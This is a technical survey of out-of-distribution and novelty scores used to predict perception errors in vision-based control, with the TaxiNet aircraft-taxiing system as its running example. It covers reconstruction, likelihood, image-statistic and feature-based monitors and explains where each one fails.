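# Out-of-distribution scores as runtime predictors of perception error

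## Perception error bounds and the idea of using novelty as a warning

Many vehicles and robots steer using quantities that a neural network estimates from camera images, such as the vehicle's distance from the middle of its lane. These estimates always contain some error, and engineers who want to prove that the vehicle will stay safe often assume that the error never exceeds a fixed bound. They cannot check that assumption directly during operation because the true position is unknown. An out-of-distribution (OOD) score, or novelty score, provides an indirect check. It rises as an input looks less like the network's training images, and a high score serves as a warning that the estimate may be badly off. The warning can fail in both directions, because the network may read an unusual image accurately or misread a familiar one.

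### The taxiing task

One example is TaxiNet, an experimental system that Boeing developed for a project of DARPA, the US military's research agency. It keeps a taxiing aircraft on the runway centreline. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu et al., 2020) describes how it works. A neural network uses each image from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's cross-track error (its sideways distance from the centreline) and heading error (its angle to the centreline). A handwritten controller turns these estimates into a steering angle. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centreline.

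Despite their names, cross-track error and heading error describe the aircraft's position and heading, which are separate from the network's mistakes. Both would usually be non-zero even if the network were perfect.

Fremont and colleagues tested TaxiNet in the X-Plane flight simulator on more than 4,000 random starts, varying the aircraft's position and angle, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. In each 30-second run, the aircraft had to get within 1.5 m of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and stay there. It met this requirement in 55.2% of the runs and left the runway in 9.1%. The team then repeated the failed runs, giving the controller the true cross-track and heading errors instead of the network's estimates. Every repeated run met the requirement, so the network's estimates, not the controller, had caused the failures.

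Taxiing is still a standard test problem. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists an image-based taxiing controller among its benchmarks.

### What a safety proof assumes

The true state of the aircraft, s, consists of its cross-track and heading errors. The network estimates this state from the camera image x, and its estimate is f(x). The perception error is the estimate minus the true state, e = f(x) − s. If the aircraft is 2 m right of the centreline and the network reports 0.5 m right, the cross-track part of the perception error is −1.5 m, counting right as positive. An error bound is a set E that a controller or proof assumes will contain every perception error, such as all errors of at most 1 m cross-track and 3 degrees in heading. A frame whose perception error lies outside E is a violation.

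Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, show that a slight increase in the size of E can make a controller unsafe. Their aircraft taxis at 5 m/s and fails if it strays 10 m from the centreline. Its commanded turn rate is tan(a·p + b·θ), where p and θ are the estimated cross-track and heading errors, a = −0.013 and b = −0.44. They collected a taxiing network's errors on test images from X-Plane and drew bounds that held chosen shares of those errors. For each bound, they computed whether any sequence of errors inside it could force an aircraft that started on the centreline off the runway within 20 seconds. The controller was safe for bounds that held up to 99.68% of the observed errors, but unsafe for a bound that held 99.7%. Other values of a and b stayed safe at 99.7%, so the tolerable bound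 depends on the controller as well as on the network.

Under the same control law, even a small persistent error can matter. If the network's heading estimate has a constant bias and its output is otherwise perfect, the aircraft settles where the commanded turn is zero, at a sideways offset of about 34 m per radian of bias. A bias of 2.5 degrees would therefore hold it 1.5 m from the centreline, which is Boeing's limit.

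A fixed bound is the simplest form of a more general device. In its proofs, *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) replaces the perception system with a function M that maps each true state s to a set M(s) containing the readings the network might give there. With a fixed error bound, M(s) is s plus every error in E. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, call such a function a perception contract if it meets two conditions, conformance and correctness. The version in Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, gives the shortest proof. Let R be a set of safe states.

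- Conformance: whenever the true state s is in R, the network's reading lies in M(s), under every weather and lighting condition that the contract covers.
- Correctness: whenever s is in R and the controller acts on any reading in M(s), the next state is also in R.

Suppose the aircraft is in R at some step. Its reading lies in M(s) by conformance, and its next state is in R by correctness. The same argument applies at every later step, so an aircraft that starts in R never leaves it.

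If the network violates the bound on even one frame, the proof no longer covers the run. The correctness condition covers only readings in M(s), so the proof can't establish where the resulting steering command takes the aircraft. The next state may lie outside R, where neither condition applies even if every later reading is accurate. This doesn't necessarily lead to an accident, because at 5 m/s one bad frame moves the aircraft very little, and the next good frame may correct the error.

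Li and colleagues estimate conformance statistically, as the fraction of n sampled frames on which the reading falls inside M(s). With probability at least 1 − δ, the true fraction is no lower than the measured one minus √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). For 10,000 frames and 99% confidence, that margin is about 1.5 percentage points. The estimate holds only for the mix of states and conditions from which the engineers sampled. Even if conditions stay the same, a bound that contains 99.68% of errors leaves out about one in 300. At ten frames a second, errors would exceed the bound every half minute on average, though such frames probably come in clusters, since neighbouring images look alike.

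Some researchers avoid assuming a fixed error bound by including a generative model of the camera in the proof, so that the verifier analyses the images themselves. They must then assume that the camera model is accurate. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, which uses taxiing as one of two case studies, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) note that the guarantee carries over to the real system only to the extent that this model is faithful.

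### Why the bound cannot be checked in operation

An onboard computer cannot check the bound on a given frame because it would have to subtract the true state from the estimate, and it does not have the true state. Miao and colleagues therefore conclude that a perception contract, which takes the true state as its input, cannot serve as a runtime monitor. A vehicle that had a trusted source of its true position everywhere would have little need for the perception network. Researchers get the true state from a simulator or laboratory equipment. For example, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, tracked a small quadcopter with a motion-capture system in a workspace 6 m square.

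One way around this is to invert the contract, so that it maps a perceived state to a set that should contain the true one. Sun and colleagues did this for a quadcopter that located its landing pad with standard marker-detection software. They trained a neural network to produce the set from the perceived position, and on their test data the set missed the true position less than 0.2% of the time. Miao and colleagues used the same idea to correct vision-based cruise control in 45 simulated scenarios that had ended in safety violations. The correction preserved safety in 73% of the scenarios, and they suggest that the remaining violations may be due to sets that did not contain the true state.

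These inverse contracts use the perception system's output, not the image. A reading of "0.4 m left of centre" therefore gives the same set of possible true positions whether the image was clear or foggy. Any sign that a particular image is bad has to come from another source, most obviously the image itself.

### Novelty as a stand-in for error

The usual argument for novelty scores makes two claims: a network must be good on inputs similar to its training data, and it should not be expected to perform well on others. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) sets out both claims before criticising them. The first is better supported, since training reduces error on such data. The second is weaker because training does not constrain the network's output on unfamiliar inputs, so that output could be anything, including the right answer.

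The use of novelty as a warning predates deep learning. In the early 1990s, Pomerleau's *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* described a small road-following network with extra outputs that reconstructed the input image. Because the network had few internal units, it could reconstruct only the kinds of road it had seen in training, so a poor reconstruction signalled an unfamiliar scene. Over a quarter mile of road, the reconstruction error had a correlation of 0.92 with the steering error. The test vehicle drove faster when the reconstruction was good, and it chose between networks for different road types by comparing their reconstructions and using the better one.

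That correlation is striking for such early work, but it comes from one stretch of road, which began as a single-lane path and became a two-lane street. The network had trained for the path, so its input became unfamiliar and difficult at the same time. Pomerleau also attributed the method's success to the network's few internal units and narrow range of training situations, neither of which is typical of a modern vision network. Another early paper, *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, treats novel inputs as an important potential source of error in industrial networks and tests a novelty measure on monitoring oil flow in pipelines.

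Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, applied the idea to robot navigation with deep networks. Their robot steered by a neural network in familiar kinds of places. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, flagged images unlike the training set, and the robot then switched to a slower, safe behaviour. In familiar environments it moved 50% faster than it could have with the safe behaviour alone. A false alarm only slows the robot, so the system can tolerate some of them. A missed error is more serious, and the design has no safeguard against a wrong reading from a familiar-looking corridor.

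### Four kinds of frame

A monitor raises an alarm when a frame's novelty score crosses a threshold. It is right when a novel frame's error is outside the bound or a familiar frame's error is inside it, and wrong in the other two cases. The tests by Fremont and colleagues include an example of each of the four cases.

| | Error inside the bound | Error outside the bound |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar frame** | Clear runway in late morning: no alarm, rightly | Runway intersection, after retraining on the whole runway: missed violation |
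| **Novel frame** | Artificial tyre mark on the runway: false alarm | Dim early-morning runway, original network: alarm, rightly |

TaxiNet tracked the centreline well in late morning but consistently failed in the dim light of early morning. After the team retrained the network on images from all daylight hours, its performance no longer depended on the time of day, which suggests that the original training set had too few early-morning images. Here the errors occurred on novel inputs, as the argument for novelty scores requires.

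Unfamiliar runway markings do not always degrade perception. Fremont and colleagues wrote a plugin to draw a tyre mark on the simulated runway, found that its effect on TaxiNet was negligible, and dropped it from the tests. An out-of-distribution score sensitive to such markings would have raised a false alarm.

The runway intersection, between about 1,350 and 1,500 m along the runway, is the dangerous case. The original TaxiNet veered off completely there. The team then retrained the network on starting positions spread evenly over the first 2,000 m, so roughly one training image in thirteen came from that stretch. The retrained network still handled it badly. The crossing hides both the centreline and the edge markings, and training on images of it does not make them visible. The problems were not limited to the intersection. One retrained version still failed in 18% of runs, even with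 training images from the same scenario that generated the tests.

These labels are partly inferred. The test team did not know at first which images Boeing had used for training, and it recorded how far the aircraft strayed in each run, not the perception error on each frame. The repeated runs with true values are the reason to attribute the straying to the network.

### In-distribution, out-of-distribution, out-of-model-scope

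An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise. But Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) observe in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that there is no generally agreed precise definition of out-of-distribution data, and that authors often leave theirs implicit. They also distinguish a shift in the distribution, which concerns populations of inputs, from a particular model's domain of competence, which concerns individual predictions. The term tends to blur these two ideas. A model can do badly on a rare input even when the distribution has not changed, because its finite training set held few examples like it.

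The most important kind of distribution shift for taxiing is covariate shift, in which the distribution of images changes but the relation between an image and its correct answer stays the same, as when a drone trained on daytime pictures flies at night. Bad weather and poor light are typical causes, and *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) adds sensor faults. Much research on novelty scores has studied classifiers that meet an unknown class, such as a cat-or-dog network shown a frog. The network cannot classify the frog correctly, so a correct novelty alarm is always also a correct error alarm. A runway at dusk still has a centreline, and the network may well report the aircraft's distance from it accurately, so a correct novelty alarm during taxiing can be a false error alarm.

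Guérin and colleagues propose to define the target by the network's errors. Let Ω(x) be the correct answer for input x. The scope of a network f is the set of inputs on which it is right:

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

An input outside this set is out-of-model-scope (OMS), and a perfect monitor raises an alarm on exactly those inputs. The definition suits classification, where an answer is right or wrong. A network that estimates a distance in metres is almost never exactly right, so for TaxiNet the equality has to give way to the error bound:

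D_f,E = { x : f(x) − Ω(x) ∈ E }

Here Ω(x) is the true state at which the camera took the image, and an out-of-model-scope frame is a violation. The scope now depends on the trained network and the error bound, which have nothing to do with how the image looks. If engineers retrain the network, some frames enter the scope and others leave it. If they tighten the bound from 2 m to 1 m, a frame with an error of 1.5 m leaves the scope even though the image is unchanged. Whether a frame is out-of-distribution depends on the training data, not on the bound or the network's errors. Guérin and colleagues went on to show on image benchmarks that even a perfect detector of out-of-distribution inputs misses some errors.

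The edge of "in-distribution" is also hard to draw. Guérin and colleagues brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, by increasing factors. One network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%, but no step is the obvious point at which the images leave the distribution. Dawn on a runway is similarly hard to classify because the light changes by the minute. Guérin and colleagues also cite a finding that in spaces with as many dimensions as an image has pixels, new samples almost never fall between the training samples. The network must therefore extrapolate even on ordinary test images, and strictly speaking, only the training images are certain to be in-distribution.

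One could instead call a set of images out-of-distribution when the network's accuracy on it drops below a chosen level. This definition is unambiguous, but it applies only to sets, so it cannot classify a single frame from a moving aircraft. By convention, most experimenters treat the held-out test images that came with the training data as in-distribution, and any images they have altered or taken from elsewhere as out-of-distribution.

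## Novelty scores computed from the image alone

The simplest monitors compute their novelty score from the camera image alone. Engineers can build such a monitor without access to the perception network, and on the vehicle it can raise an alarm before the network produces an estimate. Depending on the design, an image counts as unlike the training images if it is hard to reconstruct, improbable, or outside the usual range for properties such as brightness.

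### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder, the kind of network that Richter and Roy used on their robot, has an encoder that turns an image into a short list of numbers and a decoder that turns the list back into an image. The list is too short to hold every pixel, so training on normal frames makes both parts rely on regularities such as sky at the top and road at the bottom. The usual score is the mean squared pixel error,

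d(x, x′) = (1/WHC) Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where x′ is the reconstruction and the sum runs over all W × H pixels in C colour channels.

The score still needs a threshold. SelfOracle, a monitor for self-driving cars, gets one without any examples of failure. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a simulated car around three tracks in good conditions, trained autoencoders on the recorded images and collected the reconstruction errors. They then fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve over positive numbers with density

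f(e) = βᵅ eᵅ⁻¹ exp(−βe) / Γ(α)

They reasoned that if each pixel's error is roughly normal with its own variance, the sum of the squared errors should roughly follow a gamma distribution. For one autoencoder, the fit gave shape α = 15 and rate β = 392, which implies a mean error of 15/392 ≈ 0.038.

The engineer now chooses an accepted false-alarm rate ε, and the threshold is the error that a normal frame exceeds with probability ε. If F is the cumulative gamma distribution, θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε). For ε = 1%, one can read the answer from a chi-square table, because 2βe follows a chi-square distribution with 2α = 30 degrees of freedom. Its 99th percentile is 50.9, so

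θ = 50.9 / (2 × 392) ≈ 0.065

or about 1.7 times the mean. Accepting 5% would lower the threshold to 0.056, and accepting 0.1% would raise it to 0.076.

Thirty independent pixel errors of equal variance would produce the fitted shape value of 15. A camera frame has thousands of pixels, so their errors must be strongly correlated, probably because some ordinary scenes are harder to reconstruct than others.

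During driving, SelfOracle averages the errors of recent frames before comparing them with θ, so that one odd frame does not trigger an alarm. The alarm rate in normal conditions can differ from the chosen 1% for two reasons. Averaging narrows the spread of the errors, which tends to lower the rate. The threshold comes from training frames, which an autoencoder may reconstruct better than new ones, and this tends to raise the rate. In simulation, SelfOracle raised an alarm before 77% of crashes and road departures, up to six seconds ahead.

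The accepted rate of 1% is the share of normal frames that set off an alarm, not the share of accurately read frames that do, because the method never measures perception error.

The score averages over all pixels, so it weights each part of the image by its area. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a patch of dirt hides the centreline over 1% of the image. Even if the reconstruction is wrong by half the range at every pixel of the patch, the score rises by only 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025, about a tenth of the gap between the mean and the threshold. A change of light across the whole frame can move the score much further, although it may have little effect on the perception network's accuracy. Ferreira and colleagues add that two networks trained on the same images need not learn the same features. The autoencoder may therefore reconstruct a frame well when the perception network misreads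 it, or reconstruct it badly when the perception network reads it correctly.

Many newer detectors replace the autoencoder with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) uses one to flag unfamiliar states and actions in reinforcement learning, and the same steps apply to images. The detector adds noise to the input, uses the model to remove it and measures the squared distance between the result and the original. It raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a chosen percentile of the distances on the training data. The score depends on the amount of noise, because a model can restore almost any input after very little noise but has to generate most of the detail after a great deal, even for familiar inputs. Averaging over several noise levels reduces this dependence.

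Reconstruction scores rely on familiar inputs being reconstructed more accurately than novel ones. In *DUO*, Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) point out that a diffusion model may reconstruct novel inputs equally well or even better, so a better reconstructor does not guarantee a better score. They add a second signal, the sensitivity of the model's internal features. The combination improved the average AUROC by about six percentage points over the strongest alternatives. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen novel image scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Here it measures how well a score detects novelty, not perception errors.

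### Likelihood

A generative model can provide a more principled score. It learns a probability density p(x) over images, and training raises the density of the training images. Because a density must integrate to 1, it should be low elsewhere, so −log p(x) serves as the novelty score. Researchers usually take the logarithm to base 2 and divide by the number of pixel values, which gives a score in bits per dimension that is lower for more probable images.

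A variational autoencoder (VAE) is an autoencoder with probabilities attached. SelfOracle's fitted example used one, though only for its reconstruction error. The encoder gives a distribution q(z|x) over codes z, and the decoder gives a distribution p(x|z) over images. The density of an image is an average over all codes, which is too expensive to compute exactly, so training maximises a lower bound:

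log p(x) ≥ E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term measures how well the decoder reconstructs the image. If the decoder assumes Gaussian pixel noise of fixed variance, this term is the negative squared error, up to constants. The second term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Here it penalises a distribution over codes for differing from a fixed distribution p(z).

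A normalizing flow gives the exact density. It consists of an invertible function f that maps each image to a vector z of the same length. Training adjusts f so that the vectors of the training images follow a standard Gaussian distribution p_Z. The change-of-variables formula then gives

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The first term is high when the vector lies near the centre of the Gaussian. The second term corrects for stretching by f. In one dimension, if f doubles lengths near x, points spread over one unit cover two units after f is applied, so the density at x is twice the Gaussian density at f(x).

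### The likelihood paradox

Contrary to expectation, a model can assign higher density to novel images than to images like those it was trained on. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow, a widely used flow, on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN, a collection of house numbers from Google Street View. The CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389, where fewer bits mean higher density. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the average log density of the house numbers was about 3,300 bits higher than that of the CIFAR-10 test images.

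VAEs and PixelCNN, a model that predicts each pixel from the preceding ones, behaved the same way. Averaging five flows did not help. A flow trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 a higher likelihood, so the effect ran in only one direction. Images of a single constant colour took just 0.589 bits.

Simple statistics explain part of this. SVHN images have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them. The logarithm of a Gaussian density falls with the squared distance from the mean. So if two datasets have the same mean but variances v_p and v_q, a Gaussian of variance σ² gives the second an average log density that is higher by (v_p − v_q)/(2σ²). Nalisnick and colleagues derived a similar approximation for flows whose stretching term is the same for every image, and it predicted a higher likelihood for SVHN almost regardless of the flow's weights. They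 could also raise the likelihood of both datasets by moving the pixel values closer to mid-grey, which is similar to what fog and dusk do to images of a runway.

*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) examines how an image's complexity affects its likelihood. Averaging the pixels of random-noise images over larger and larger blocks raised the likelihood at each step. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between log-likelihood and compressed file size across the paper's datasets was below −0.9. File size alone would therefore have performed about the same as the generative model at detecting novel images.

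The structure of flows may explain this. Many flows split the pixels into two groups, use a network to predict one group from the other, and assign a high likelihood when the predictions are accurate. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) found in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* that the network relies heavily on neighbouring pixels, which tend to have similar colours in any picture. A flow trained on photographs of clothing could therefore predict the pixels of handwritten digits equally well.

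Could a better model remove the paradox? Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, start from an identity that helps to answer this. If P is the distribution of familiar images, Q that of novel ones, p_θ the model and H the entropy, then

E_P[log p_θ] − E_Q[log p_θ] = KL(Q ‖ p_θ) − KL(P ‖ p_θ) + H(Q) − H(P)

The left side should be positive. For a perfect model, KL(P ‖ p_θ) is zero, but the left side is still negative if the familiar images are more varied than the novel ones by more than KL(Q ‖ p_θ). A perfect model can therefore fail when novel images are simple and not too improbable under P. If novel images have zero density under P, KL(Q ‖ p_θ) is infinite and a perfect model detects them. House numbers presumably have almost no density under a distribution of photographs of dogs and trucks, so part of the SVHN result must come from errors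 in the model.

These errors are hard to notice because flows trained on CIFAR-10 do not generate house numbers, even though they give them a high density. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) explain this by distinguishing density from probability. The probability of a region is roughly its density times its volume. Simple images can vary in fewer ways, so they occupy a region with very little volume, which can have a high density and still contain almost no probability. Kamkari and colleagues propose calling an image familiar only if its likelihood is high and the model's density around it extends in many directions. Density also depends on the coordinates used to describe the image, which makes a high value even harder to interpret.

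Newer generative models have not removed the problem so far. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) trained a modern continuous flow on CIFAR-10 and obtained an AUROC of 0.105 against SVHN. Serrà and colleagues had measured 0.083 with Glow in 2019. Reversing the score would have worked much better in both cases, but nobody would know in advance when to reverse it.

### Correcting the likelihood

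One remedy is to divide out whatever the likelihood measures besides content. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a second, "background" model on images in which they had replaced randomly chosen pixel values. This damages the objects but leaves much of the general statistics intact. Their score is

LLR(x) = log p_θ(x) − log p_θ₀(x)

where p_θ₀ is the background model and a low value indicates novelty. If both models capture the background equally well, its contribution cancels. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and SVHN as the novel one, the AUROC rose from 0.095 to 0.931.

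Serrà and colleagues replaced the background model with an ordinary image compressor. Their score is S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x), where L(x) is the compressed size and both terms are in bits per dimension. This is also a likelihood ratio, because compressing an image to L bits implicitly assigns it a probability of 2⁻ᴸ. For Glow, this score raised the AUROC against SVHN from 0.083 to 0.950.

Both corrections involve a guess about what novel images look like. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) describes them as tests of the familiar distribution against a stand-in for the unknown novel one. *Resultant* (2024) shows that subtracting the background term widens the average gap between familiar and novel images only if the background model gives the novel images a higher likelihood than the familiar ones. This condition holds when CIFAR-10 is familiar and the house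 numbers in SVHN are novel, but it need not hold for other pairs of datasets. When Bomatter and colleagues trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the compression correction lowered the AUROC against SVHN from 0.179 to 0.077.

The corrections also suit a different kind of novelty from the one that matters most on a runway. They are designed to cancel background statistics and keep the objects. Under covariate shift, the runway is still there, but the light, contrast and texture change. A correction that worked perfectly might therefore cancel the signal an engineer wants.

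Bomatter and colleagues drop the likelihood and examine the vector z itself. For a familiar image its 3,072 numbers should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. One statistic tests whether they have the right spread of values and another whether they are correlated with one another. The score is the more extreme of the two results, relative to held-out familiar images. It reached an AUROC of 0.946 against SVHN, but only 0.671 against CelebA. The team also tried it on corrupted CIFAR-10 images:

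| Corruption | AUROC of the likelihood | AUROC of the test on z |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast change | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| Motion blur | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| Fog | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| JPEG compression | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| Brightness change | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Snow | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The likelihood is worse than chance at detecting contrast changes, blur and fog, all of which smooth an image or flatten its contrast. The test on z is better on average, but how well it detects a corruption has little relation to how dangerous that corruption is to a vehicle. It detects JPEG compression almost perfectly, although a network could probably still find the centreline in a compressed image. Fog, which can hide the centreline, is one of the two corruptions it detects worst. The test also gives high scores to some familiar images with large plain backgrounds, so a clear sky over a runway might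 raise the score too.

Such sensitivity to image processing can inflate results. Bomatter and colleagues cite a diffusion-based detector that separated CIFAR-10 from CelebA with an AUROC of 0.999 when its developers enlarged the smaller images to match the larger ones. The AUROC fell to 0.502 when they shrank the larger images instead, because the detector had been picking up the blur from resizing.

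Kim and Yoon still use the flow's likelihood, but they add noise to each image before computing it, with more noise for images that look less like the training set. The extra noise makes unfamiliar images more complex, which lowers their likelihood. A variant that gives the flow only the noise performed about as well. In that variant, all the information about novelty comes from the similarity measure that sets the noise level, and that measure uses a separate pretrained network.

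### Brightness, saturation, entropy and edges

The cheapest approach does without a learned model of images. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, use it in a landing experiment. For every training image they compute four numbers:

- brightness, the overall lightness of the image
- saturation, the strength of its colours
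- entropy, which is high when pixel values are spread widely and low when most are alike
- edge amount, the quantity of sharp transitions between light and dark

They fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, to each of the four properties and use a quantile, for example 1%, to set an interval that excludes extreme values. In operation, the monitor computes the same properties and raises an alarm if any falls outside its interval. If each interval excludes 1% of the training images, the monitor will flag between 1% and 4% of them, depending on how often the same image is extreme in several properties.

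When this monitor raises an alarm, an engineer can see which property caused it. The monitor also flags frames that are too dark or too flat, whereas a flow might give them a high likelihood. Ferreira and colleagues consider such signal-processing methods good at detecting sensor defects and changes in lighting or weather, but poor at detecting subtle changes in content. The monitor also misses unusual combinations of properties because it checks each property against a separate interval. A dim image may be normal at dusk and a sharply detailed one normal at noon, so an image that is both dim and sharply detailed passes even if the training set contains nothing like it.

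None of the four numbers depends on where the runway is. Mirroring an image from left to right leaves all four unchanged but reverses the sign of the true cross-track error. A network that output "2 m left" for both images would be badly wrong on at least one of them, yet the monitor would score them the same. Reconstruction and likelihood scores do depend on how the pixels are arranged, but their formulas include neither the perception network's estimate nor the true state. Replacing an accurate network with a poor one would therefore not change any image's score, as long as the monitor stayed the same.

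That independence makes image-only monitors easy to develop separately. Ferreira and colleagues consider them effective when the intended operating conditions are clearly defined and the perception network reliably makes no errors within them. TaxiNet did not meet the second condition, because it still failed at the runway intersection after training on images of it.

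## Novelty scores computed from the network's features, outputs and weights

A monitor can also compute its novelty score from what happens inside the perception network as it processes an image. In *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, Sharma, Azizan and Pavone (2021) use a version of TaxiNet with about 11.2 million weights. Its layers turn each camera image x into 512 numbers, the features h(x). A last linear layer then turns the features into a cross-track error in metres and a heading error in radians:

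f(x) = W h(x) + b

where W is a 2 × 512 matrix and b holds two constants. A score can draw on the features, the outputs or the weights. Unlike an image-only score, it generally changes when engineers retrain the network.

### Mahalanobis distance

The best-known feature score comes from work on classifiers, *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* by Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018). For each class c, they average the features of its n_c training images to get a mean μ_c. A single covariance matrix S, shared by all classes, describes how the features of all n training images spread around their class means:

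μ_c = (1/n_c) Σ h(xᵢ), summed over the images of class c

S = (1/n) Σ (h(xᵢ) − μ_c(i)) (h(xᵢ) − μ_c(i))ᵀ, summed over all images, where c(i) is the class of image i

The novelty score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

D²(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

The inverse of S weights each deviation by how rare it was in training. If two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.01, a deviation of 1 adds 0.25 to the score if it is in the first feature and 100 if it is in the second.

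The formula models each class's features as a Gaussian distribution. Lee and colleagues point out that if the classes were Gaussian with a shared covariance, the class probabilities would have exactly the form that a standard classifier's last layer gives them. But probabilities of that form don't imply Gaussian features, and Lee and colleagues suggest only that the features might be Gaussian. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a normality test on a classifier's features, and the test rejected normality for every class. The distance may still rank images usefully, but it can't be interpreted as a log density.

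TaxiNet has no classes, so the simplest adaptation treats all the training images as one class, with a single mean and covariance. This can fail if the features trace a curve as the aircraft moves from one side of the runway to the other. The distance is smallest at the mean, and the mean of a curve can lie in a region that contains no training features.

*Task Agnostic and Post-hoc Unseen Distribution Detection* (Dua, Yang and colleagues, 2022) replaces the classes with clusters. The method fits a mixture of Gaussians to the training features, with a separate mean and covariance for each cluster, and takes the distance to the nearest cluster. Because the right number of clusters is unknown, it repeats this for several numbers and combines the results. In a test on a network that estimates a young patient's age from a hand X-ray, it detected doubled brightness with an AUROC of 0.92, but a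 20% increase with only 0.58. The test measured how well the method detected altered images, but not whether the age estimates had become worse.

### The energy score and why regression has none

A classifier's last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by dividing each exponential by their sum. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use the sum itself. In its simplest form, their score is

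energy(x) = −log Σ exp(f_c(x))

where f_c(x) is the logit of class c. High energy indicates novelty. The largest logit dominates the sum, so the energy is low when at least one class has a large logit.

Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy by 5, so the energy contains information that the probabilities don't. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 classifier assigned its chosen class a probability of 1.0 for a familiar image and 0.99 for a house number, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

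Each training step raises the correct logit and lowers the others. Once the correct logit is the largest, this tends to lower the energy of training images. But the training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't require familiar images to have low energy. *TriScore* (2026) notes another weakness, which is that some classes have systematically larger logits whatever the image shows. It subtracts the average logits before computing the energy.

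TaxiNet outputs a distance and an angle, so an energy score computed from them would be meaningless. If distances to the right of the centreline are positive, an aircraft with zero heading error would have an energy of −2.13 when it is 2 m right of the centreline and −0.13 when it is 2 m left. The left side of the runway would therefore score as more novel than the right, and changing from metres to feet would change the scores.

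Liu and colleagues start from a more general definition that covers continuous outputs. If energy(x, y) measures how badly an answer y fits image x, then

energy(x) = −log ∫ exp(−energy(x, y)) dy

For a network trained to minimise squared error, the natural choice is energy(x, y) = ‖y − f(x)‖²/(2σ²), where σ² is a fixed variance. The integral is then that of a Gaussian centred on the network's estimate, and its value does not depend on where the centre is. For two outputs, the energy score is therefore −log(2πσ²) for every image, familiar or not. A regression network has no equivalent of the free overall level of a classifier's logits, which can vary with the image.

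One common substitute is a network that outputs a variance σ²(x) alongside each estimate μ(x). Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, describe the training, which minimises the negative log of a Gaussian density. Up to a constant, this is

(y − μ(x))²/(2σ²(x)) + ½ log σ²(x)

The first term penalises a small variance where the error is large, and the second penalises a large variance everywhere. The network learns to predict a high variance on the kinds of training image where its error is large, but the formula doesn't make it do so on unfamiliar images. Researchers try to detect those using distances between features, disagreement among several networks, or the weights. None of these is a complete solution. Gustafsson and colleagues tested ten methods, including ensembles and two feature scores,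 and all of them became badly overconfident on many shifted datasets.

### Nearest neighbours and boxes

Nearest-neighbour scores avoid the Gaussian assumption. Sun and colleagues scale each feature vector to length 1 and compute its distance to the k-th closest training image, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10. They usually set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass. The method needs no classes, so it works unchanged for regression. It must store every training image's features, which take up about 60 megabytes for 30,000 taxiing images with 512 features each.

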